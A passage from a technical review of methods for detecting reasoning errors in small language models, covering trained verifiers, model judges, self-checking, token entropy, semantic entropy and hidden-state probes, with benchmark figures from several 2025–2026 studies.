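A verifier with a good F1 score can still raise many false alarms when flawed solutions are rare. On the GSM8K part of the benchmark, GPRM-4B located 61.3% of first errors and accepted 92.0% of sound solutions. If 5% of solutions were flawed, at most 29% of the steps it flagged would be real first errors.

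### Verifiers outside their training data

The same 4-billion-parameter verifier that scored 83.0 on ProcessBench did badly on long proofs. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had it choose one of 16 proofs of an olympiad problem, it picked a correct one 33.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for random choice. It accepted about 79% of the proofs, although only about 30% were correct.

Training the same model on Lean-checked proofs produced a verifier that picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time and did better on three other tests of proof checking, but scored only 74.9 on ProcessBench. It may have lost points there for being stricter than the people who labelled the benchmark. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution, while Lean rejects any step that it can't complete from what the model wrote.

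In this study, larger models did better only up to a point. On the researchers' own proof benchmark, the trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters each labelled every step correctly in about 75% of proofs. The model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 21 percentage points lower, and before training it often failed to produce readable labels.

Most process reward models are trained only on mathematics. *LSR-Ben* tested 22 verifiers and general models on 3,595 science and logic solutions, in which nearly two thirds of the errors were invalid inferences. Both kinds of model did markedly worse in science and logic than in mathematics. The process reward models tended to overlook errors, while the general models tended to flag too many. It would be sensible to measure a verifier's error rates on a sample labelled by people before using it on legal or medical reasoning.

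Running a verifier during generation can also take more compute than running the small model it checks. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) uses a 7-billion-parameter verifier to guide a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model averaged 63.1% over five benchmarks in the best setting and 59.5% in a setting with weaker guidance, where it generated about 10,000 tokens per MATH problem.

### General models as judges

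A general model can act as a judge without special training. It receives the question, the numbered steps and an instruction to find the first error, and it can explain its verdict in words. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, larger models scored much higher. Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters scored 32.6, 52.2 and 61.2, even though each verdict was a majority vote over eight attempts.

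Solving a problem and judging a solution are evidently different skills. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers about 91% of GSM8K questions correctly when it writes out its steps, but it scored only 36.5 when judging GSM8K solutions. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to solve mathematical problems, its accuracy on such problems rose from 30.0% to 47.5%, but its ProcessBench score fell from 74.3 to 71.2.

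A small judge may find it harder to decide whether a solution contains an error than to locate the error. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B was given only flawed solutions and had to name the first wrong step. It was right for 52.0% of the solutions from GSM8K, 38.0% from MATH and 33.0% from Omni-MATH. Guessing from the position of the step would have been right at most about 19% to 23% of the time. Mistral-Small-24B, more than three times the size, did slightly worse on all three sets.

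Much larger judges still accept invalid arguments when the mathematics is advanced. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, accepted 95.2% of valid proofs but rejected only 38.7% of invalid ones. GPT-5.5, at its highest effort setting, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs. Its score fell to 55.1% when rejections counted only if they also matched experts' judgments of what was wrong and where, which shows that a judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason.

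### Small models as their own judges

Most of the evidence suggests that small models cannot reliably find their own errors without a separate verifier. In Advani's study, self-critique slightly lowered the quality of the traces. In Li, Wang and colleagues' puzzles, Qwen3-8B's own checks caught fewer than a third of its underivable results.

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) compared self-checking with a separate verifier on questions that require combining facts from several passages. The reasoning came from five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model had to write its reasoning as a series of single facts, each stating a relation between two things, such as "Ana Ruiz, born in, Seville" (an invented example).

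After every step, the verifier compares the new fact with the passages and the earlier steps. If Ana Ruiz does not appear in the passages, the step has an attribution error. If, according to the passages, she studied in Seville and was born in Cádiz, the step has a logical error because it uses the wrong relation. The verifier can also reject a circular chain of facts or an answer that is wrong despite valid steps. It returns an explanation and a suggested correction, and the generator has up to three attempts to revise the step before continuing.

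| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No check | 76.7% |
| The generator checks itself | 75.2% |
| Separate verifier (SAFE) | about 85.5% |

Self-checking lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B from 80.7% to 75.1%, so the problem isn't limited to the smallest models. The separate verifier was a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, no larger than several of the generators. A small model therefore doesn't necessarily need a bigger model to check it during use, but the verifier does seem to need training. Kwon and colleagues prepared the training data with a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, which added errors to valid reasoning and wrote the diagnoses and corrections that the verifier should learn to give.

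Some of the gain may come from the verifier supplying knowledge of the task rather than from finding errors. The researchers trained it on the same three benchmarks they used for testing, and its output includes hints about how to continue. Fine-tuning the generators on the verifier's training examples would help to separate the two effects.

The test conditions were also favourable. Every question came with the passages that contain the answer, mixed with irrelevant ones. Kwon and colleagues had removed the 3% to 14% of validation questions for which their program could not find a complete path through the evidence. SAFE checks whether a passage supports a step, not whether the passage is true. Reasoning that doesn't break down into single facts, such as a long calculation, would need another kind of check.

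## Reading warning signs in token probabilities, repeated samples and hidden states

A trained verifier is a second model that someone has to build and run, but the model that writes a trace also produces signals: the probability of each token, the spread of its answers across repeated samples, and its hidden states. Anyone running a small model on their own hardware can read all three, whereas many commercial services return little more than the text. These signals can indicate how likely the model was to produce what it wrote, or how closely a step resembles earlier mistakes, but a step can be highly probable and still be invalid.

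### Entropy and perplexity

Before it writes a token, a model may put nearly all the probability on one candidate or spread it over several. Token entropy measures the spread:

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}p_t(v)\log_2 p_t(v)$$

Here *p*ₜ(*v*) is the probability of token *v* at position *t*. The entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability, and 1 bit if two tokens have 50% each.

Perplexity scores a stretch of text by the probabilities of the tokens that the model actually wrote. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

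$$\text{perplexity}=2^{-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_i}$$

A perplexity of 1 means that every token had a probability of 100%, and a text whose tokens each had a probability of 50% would have a perplexity of 2.

In the wire problem, token entropy may flag the wrong number but miss the false result that follows from it. Suppose, using invented figures, that after "4 ×" the model gives 60% probability to 6 (wrong), 30% to 12 (right) and 10% to one other token. The entropy is 1.30 bits, high enough to be a warning. But once the model has written "4 × 6 =", 24 is the obvious next token. If 24 gets 95% and one other token gets 5%, the entropy drops to 0.29 bits, so the false result looks safe.

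Averaging across a sentence hides the warning further. If "This means she got 4 × 6 = 24 pieces" is ten tokens, with the 6 at 60% and the other nine at 95%, its perplexity is 1.10. A correct ten-token sentence that opens with an unusual word at 20%, with the other nine at 95%, has a perplexity of 1.23. A detector that flags high perplexity would flag the correct sentence first, because unusual wording lowers token probabilities just as doubtful reasoning does. If the model also gave the 6 a probability of 95%, the token probabilities would give no warning at all.

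Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, tested token entropy as a way to detect hallucination on questions about internet standards. The reasoning models' traces averaged more than 1,000 tokens, and token entropy had an AUROC of 53%, barely better than guessing.

### Agreement between repeated answers

Sampling the same question several times gives a different kind of evidence, because answers that disagree can't all be right. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer.

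Comparing answers as strings of text would exaggerate the disagreement. Ten replies that all mean 22 but use different words would count as ten different answers, with an entropy of 3.3 bits. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, avoids this by first grouping the answers by meaning. A natural language inference classifier can do the grouping by putting two answers together if each entails the other. If a share *q*ₖ of the samples falls into group *k*, a simple version of the measure is

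$$H_{\text{sem}}=-\sum_{k}q_k\log_2 q_k$$

In the ribbon problem, Ana cuts 3 yards into 4-inch pieces, gives 5 away and has 22 left. Suppose a model answers the problem ten times. Six replies give 22. Three give 27 because they don't subtract the 5 pieces, and one gives 31 because it uses 4 feet to a yard instead of 3.

| Ten samples | Share with the most common answer | Semantic entropy | Most common answer |
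|---|---|---|---|
| six of 22, three of 27, one of 31 | 60% | 1.30 bits | right |
| ten of 22 | 100% | 0 bits | right |
| ten of 27 | 100% | 0 bits | wrong |

In Lu, Liu and colleagues' test, semantic entropy had the highest AUROC of seven detectors, at 85%. SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions between samples, scored 71%, and the other five scored below 54%. The researchers built the test partly by keeping questions on which repeated answers agreed closely enough, so these figures may not hold for ordinary questions. Semantic entropy was also by far the slowest method, and could take two hours for an input of about 1,000 tokens, because longer texts contain more claims to compare.

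Agreement on the answer also doesn't show which step went wrong. If a model subtracted nothing from the 36 penguins in all ten samples and answered 12 each time, the samples would agree perfectly and the answer would be right, despite the faulty subtraction.

### A mistake the model makes every time

Sampling fails to detect the case in the last row of the table, and token probabilities tend to fail too. A model that reaches a particular wrong answer 60% of the time has only a 0.6% chance of giving it in all ten samples, but a model that reaches it 95% of the time has a 60% chance. Ten identical wrong answers are therefore most likely when the model strongly favours the mistake, in which case the tokens that lead to it will usually have high probabilities and low entropy.

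*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) counts an error as self-consistent only if the greedy answer and 15 random samples are all wrong and mean the same thing.

The count also depends on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software draws a token. A low temperature can make a model look more consistent than it is. *Too Consistent to Detect* used a temperature of 0.5, which turns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% into 78%, 20% and 2%. If the whole answer depended on that one token, the chance of drawing the most likely answer ten times in a row would rise from 0.6% to about 9%.

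Lu, Liu and colleagues found that some long, wrong traces had lower semantic entropy than correct ones. After reading the wrong traces, they concluded that the model had kept returning to the same false claim and trying to fix it, which made its output more uniform. Low entropy caused by this repetition is not evidence that the claim is true.

### How much step-by-step prompting weakens detection

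Step-by-step prompting can change the warning signs of hallucination as well as the model's answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) compared detectors with and without step-by-step prompting on four models of at least 7 billion parameters: Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The DeepSeek model normally reasons before it replies, so they inserted an empty thinking block to prevent this.

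They tried three prompts without worked examples. One was "Think about it step by step." Least-to-most prompting asked the model which subproblems it had to solve first, and minimum reasoning path prompting asked it to fit as many basic operations as possible into each step.

A pilot experiment on multiple-choice questions used only the probabilities of the answer options. The table gives the results for the plain "step by step" prompt. AUROC measures how well those probabilities separate wrong answers from right ones.

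| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, without → with steps | Fall in entropy | AUROC, without → with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 90.5% → 97.7% | 72% | 86.0% → 77.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 90.2% → 95.0% | 49% | 79.8% → 74.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 80.8% → 91.6% | 54% | 80.0% → 76.1% |
| DeepSeek distilled 8B, ARC-Challenge | 67.4% → 87.9% | 93% | 78.2% → 70.2% |
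| DeepSeek distilled 8B, CommonsenseQA | 59.3% → 72.4% | 93% | 73.1% → 68.3% |
| DeepSeek distilled 8B, MMLU | 54.6% → 77.4% | 87% | 71.8% → 64.2% |

In every row, the model became more accurate and its entropy fell, but its probabilities became less useful for detecting its errors. One likely reason is that the final letter mostly repeats the conclusion already reached in the trace. If the trace ends in favour of option B, "B" will get a high probability whether or not the argument for it is sound.

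AUROC could also fall without any masking if steps mainly correct wrong answers that had low probabilities, since the remaining errors would be those that already had high probabilities without steps. This is probably not the whole explanation. When Cheng and colleagues plotted the probabilities for questions that the DeepSeek model got wrong with steps, the wrong answers tended to have low probabilities without steps and high ones with them.

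However, the Llama accuracies are surprisingly high. Kurtulush measured 71.3% for the same model on MMLU questions with step-by-step reasoning, which is 20 points lower. A scoring error would also affect the AUROC, so the direction of the change is more certain than the exact figures.

The main experiment covered eight detectors, three sets of factual questions (HaluEval, PopQA and TriviaQA) and a set of news articles to summarise. The researchers labelled each output right or wrong in two ways, by matching text and by comparing meaning. With four models and three prompts, that makes 768 combinations. AUROC fell in 440 of them, or 57%. The published tables cover only 726 combinations, because they omit one detector's results for the DeepSeek model and for the summaries, so the share is closer to 61%.

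The next table shows the falls for each detector. The last column gives the average of the published scores for Llama-3.1-8B on the factual questions with the plain "step by step" prompt.

| Detector | What it measures | AUROC fell in | Average AUROC, without → with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized Certainty | how sure the model rates itself when asked | 42 of 54 | 70.1% → 62.7% |
| SelfCheckGPT-Prompt | whether the model finds support for a sentence in other samples | 68 of 96 | 63.8% → 57.9% |
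| Sharpness | how concentrated internal activations are | 68 of 96 | 71.2% → 69.3% |
| Perplexity | token probabilities | 64 of 96 | 71.3% → 69.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT-NLI | contradictions between 20 samples | 56 of 96 | 63.4% → 63.7% |
| Hidden Score | spread of hidden states in one response | 53 of 96 | 63.7% → 60.8% |
| EigenScore | spread of hidden states across 15 samples | 48 of 96 | 68.6% → 66.7% |
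| Attention Score | attention patterns in one response | 41 of 96 | 60.3% → 57.2% |

Detection by asking the model about its own output declined most. When asked with least-to-most prompting what Walter Matthau's first film was, one model gave a wrong answer and claimed to have relied on sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling still showed some uncertainty, since the right answer, *The Kentuckian*, appeared in 3 of 15 samples in one test and 1 of 20 in another.

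Most other detectors lose an average of only two or three points on Llama-3.1-8B. Cheng and colleagues conclude that more advanced detectors lose their usual advantage over perplexity when the model writes steps. But the advanced detectors had no such advantage on this model, because perplexity already had the highest average without steps.

The reported AUROCs also make the detectors look better than they would be in use. None in the tables is below 50%, although many are within a point of it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the SelfCheckGPT-Prompt score rises with correctness on the factual questions but falls as correctness rises on the summaries, yet its AUROC is above 50% for both. The researchers seem to have reversed any score that pointed the wrong way, and someone without the correct answers would not know when to do that.

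The experiment measured wrong answers to factual questions and poor summaries, not invalid reasoning steps. It is good evidence that a detector tuned on direct answers needs to be retested on step-by-step output, but it can't establish how well these signals identify invalid steps.

### What a probe does

The hidden states from which a model computes its token probabilities may contain information that the probabilities do not. In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe studies in which simple probes could detect from certain layers of a model whether its answer was correct.

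A linear probe multiplies each number in a hidden state **h** by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total to a probability:

$$P(\text{error})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)}}$$

A simplified hidden state might have only two numbers, 1.2 and 0.4. Weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5 then give a total of 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 82%. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers. To score a step, the software usually averages the hidden states of the tokens in that step.

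Training finds the weights that best separate steps labelled good from steps labelled bad, so a probe needs labels, like any verifier. Running a probe takes far less compute than running a verifier, because the model has already computed the hidden states. But a probe may learn something that merely accompanies errors in the training data. If most bad steps in that data come from geometry problems, a probe that recognises geometry will score well on similar data but poorly on algebra.

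### GeoReason

In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) start from the idea that hidden states change smoothly from step to step while reasoning is correct and jump at the first error. Their system, GeoReason, has two versions. One needs the true labels and is meant to show how much information the hidden states hold. The other is a detector that can be used in practice and is trained to imitate the first.

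The version with labels works as follows:

1. Run the model over the finished trace and average the last layer's hidden states within each step.
2. Subtract the average of the steps labelled correct in that trace, and divide by their spread. This removes much of what is specific to the topic.
3. Keep only the 16 directions in which first errors stand out most from correct steps.
4. Measure the path along these directions: where each step is, how far it moved, how much the movement changed from the step before, and whether it turned.
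5. Feed these measurements to a small neural network, which returns the probability that the step is wrong.

Point 3 uses a method called contrastive principal component analysis. If μ₁ and *C*₁ are the mean and covariance of the first errors, and μ₀ and *C*₀ those of the correct steps, the chosen directions are the leading eigenvectors of

$$M=(\mu_1-\mu_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0)^{\top}+C_1-\alpha C_0$$

The first term favours directions where the averages differ. The others favour directions where errors vary a lot and correct steps vary little. α, which is 1 in the experiments, sets the penalty for variation among correct steps.

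Suppose the positions of five steps along one direction are 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 4.1 and 2.0. The jump of 2.8 from step 3 to step 4 marks step 4 as the likely first error, even though step 5 moves part of the way back. The study found a similar return, with about 84% of first errors falling outside the main cluster of correct steps (one standard deviation) but only 41% of later steps doing so.

Alvarez and Baheri also prove that a threshold will find the first error with high probability, provided that the error causes a jump clearly larger than the normal fluctuations. The maximum chance of a false alarm before the error grows with the number of correct steps that precede it. If each correct step has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 20 of them give up to a 20% chance. They assume rather than prove that real errors cause such jumps, so this has to be tested in experiments.

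The usable version of the detector has no labels when it runs, so it can't compute the average of the correct steps. It is a recurrent neural network trained on both the true labels and the other version's probabilities. It processes the raw hidden states of the whole trace forwards and backwards, so it works only after the model has finished writing. It flags the first step whose score crosses a threshold.

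The experiments used a Qwen, a Llama and a Mistral model. The study doesn't give their sizes, so it is no evidence about models under 3 billion parameters in particular. These are the results on ProcessBench, the set of mathematical solutions with expert labels for the first error:

| Detector | AUROC for steps | First error found |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 51.2% | 43.2% |
| Token entropy | 57.1% | 46.3% |
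| LLM-Check (attention) | 61.9% | 43.8% |
| Linear probe | 67.8% | 24.4% |
| GeoReason, usable detector | 75.0% | 34.4% |
| GeoReason, with true labels | 91.0% | 68.7% |

Both versions had higher AUROC than the entropy, probing and attention baselines on familiar data, which supports the claim in the study's summary that they beat those baselines. But the usable detector found the first error less often than entropy, perplexity or LLM-Check did.

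The two columns can disagree because the AUROC counts every step after the first error as wrong. If a ten-step trace fails at step 3, eight steps count as wrong, and a detector that gives high scores only from step 6 onwards gets credit for five of them without locating the first error. The second column may also favour detectors that rarely flag anything, since they will be right about most sound traces if the column includes them.

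The 91.0% is a doubtful measure of what the hidden states contain, because the labels enter the calculation directly. If the hidden states were pure noise and a trace had four correct steps, each correct step would have an expected squared distance of 0.75 units from the average of the correct steps, because it is included in that average. A step labeled wrong is left out of the average, so its expected squared distance would be 1.25 units, and it would look unusual only because of its label. This effect can't explain the whole score, which dropped to 59.2% when the researchers left ProcessBench out of the training data, a change that should not have removed the effect. But it may help explain why this version worked almost equally well on every model, with AUROCs between 90.1% and 91.7%.

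The usable detector did not transfer between models. It reached about 94% when the researchers trained and tested it on the same model, and between 33.4% and 58.5% on a different one. This is unsurprising, because each model has its own internal coordinates and the hundredth number in a Qwen hidden state has no fixed relation to the hundredth in a Llama one. A user could train a new detector for each model. The failure on new data is more worrying, because a user can't collect labels for every kind of question in advance:

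| Test data | AUROC when training included it | AUROC when training left it out |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| PRM800K | 99.8% | 51.3% |
| HaluEval | 88.4% | 58.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 96.5% | 51.4% |

The 99.8% on PRM800K needs explaining, since expert labellers rarely agree that closely and the version that had the labels reached only 98.5%. The detector may have learned where errors occur in those traces. It reads each trace in both directions, so it can work out how far a step is from the end.

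If the labelled traces in a dataset stop at the first error, a detector can score well from step position alone. For example, if half of the traces are flawed and all have ten steps, a rule that gives the last step a high score and every other step a low one has an AUROC of 97%. The collapse to 51.3% fits a detector that relied on position, as does the 9.7% of first errors that it found when PRM800K was new to it. A difference in writing style between good and bad steps could produce the same pattern. A baseline that receives only each step's position and the trace's length would help to distinguish the two explanations.

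### Scoring a trace while the model writes it

A detector that works during generation could stop a bad trace early. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes for this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and an 8-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1. Their dataset had more than 10,000 traces on multi-step factual questions and BIG-Bench Hard tasks, with each sentence treated as a step.

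The system gives each step two scores. The step score estimates whether the current sentence introduces something wrong or unsupported. It uses a weighted average of the sentence's hidden states, in which the last token counts about 2.7 times as much as the first, because later tokens can draw on more of the sentence. The running score estimates whether the reasoning so far has gone wrong overall. It uses the same average and the step score, and can fall if the model corrects itself.

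Training gives the running score extra weight at the last step and penalises it for staying low when the step score is high. When the running score *r* is below the step score *s*, the penalty is (*s* − *r*)²*s*². If *r* is 0.3, the penalty is 0.29 for a step score of 0.9 but only 0.0016 for a step score of 0.4, so a high step score pulls the running score up much more than a low one does.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek distilled 8B |
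|---|---|---|---|
| Step score, AUROC | 87.8% | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Running score, AUROC over all steps | 87.3% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| Running score at the last step, AUROC | 72.7% | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| Running score at the last step, accuracy | 78.0% | 76.1% | 87.5% |
| Share of wrong final answers | 73.5% | 66.6% | 48.3% |

The step scores were well above those of a probe that averages all the text so far, which had AUROCs of 82.3%, 81.0% and 90.4%. The choice of layer mattered less. On Llama, the AUROC rose from 82.7% near the input to 88.0% in the middle layers and was still 87.2% near the output.

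At the last step, the probe's accuracy on Llama's traces is 78.0%, only a few points better than always predicting "wrong", which would be right about 73.5% of the time. The probe adds much more on the DeepSeek model, where always making the same prediction would be right only about half the time.

Catching early errors matters most for a live detector, but this one usually missed them. In the first third of Llama's traces, the step probes flagged only 31% to 34% of the wrong steps, against more than 80% in the last third. Wrong steps were rarer early on, and a lower threshold there would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms. In the published examples, the running score rose quickly after an error and fell only after several good steps, so a system that stopped generation at a high score could cut off a trace that had already recovered.

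Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the labels after it was told whether each final answer was right. The researchers discarded traces whose last running label did not match whether the final answer was right. Human experts reviewed 5% of the rest and agreed with more than 96% of the labels. But under the matching rule, a trace with a correct answer always counts as sound by its end, even if its reasoning was invalid. If the penguin trace had been in the data, its last running label would have been "correct", and the probe would have learned to accept it.
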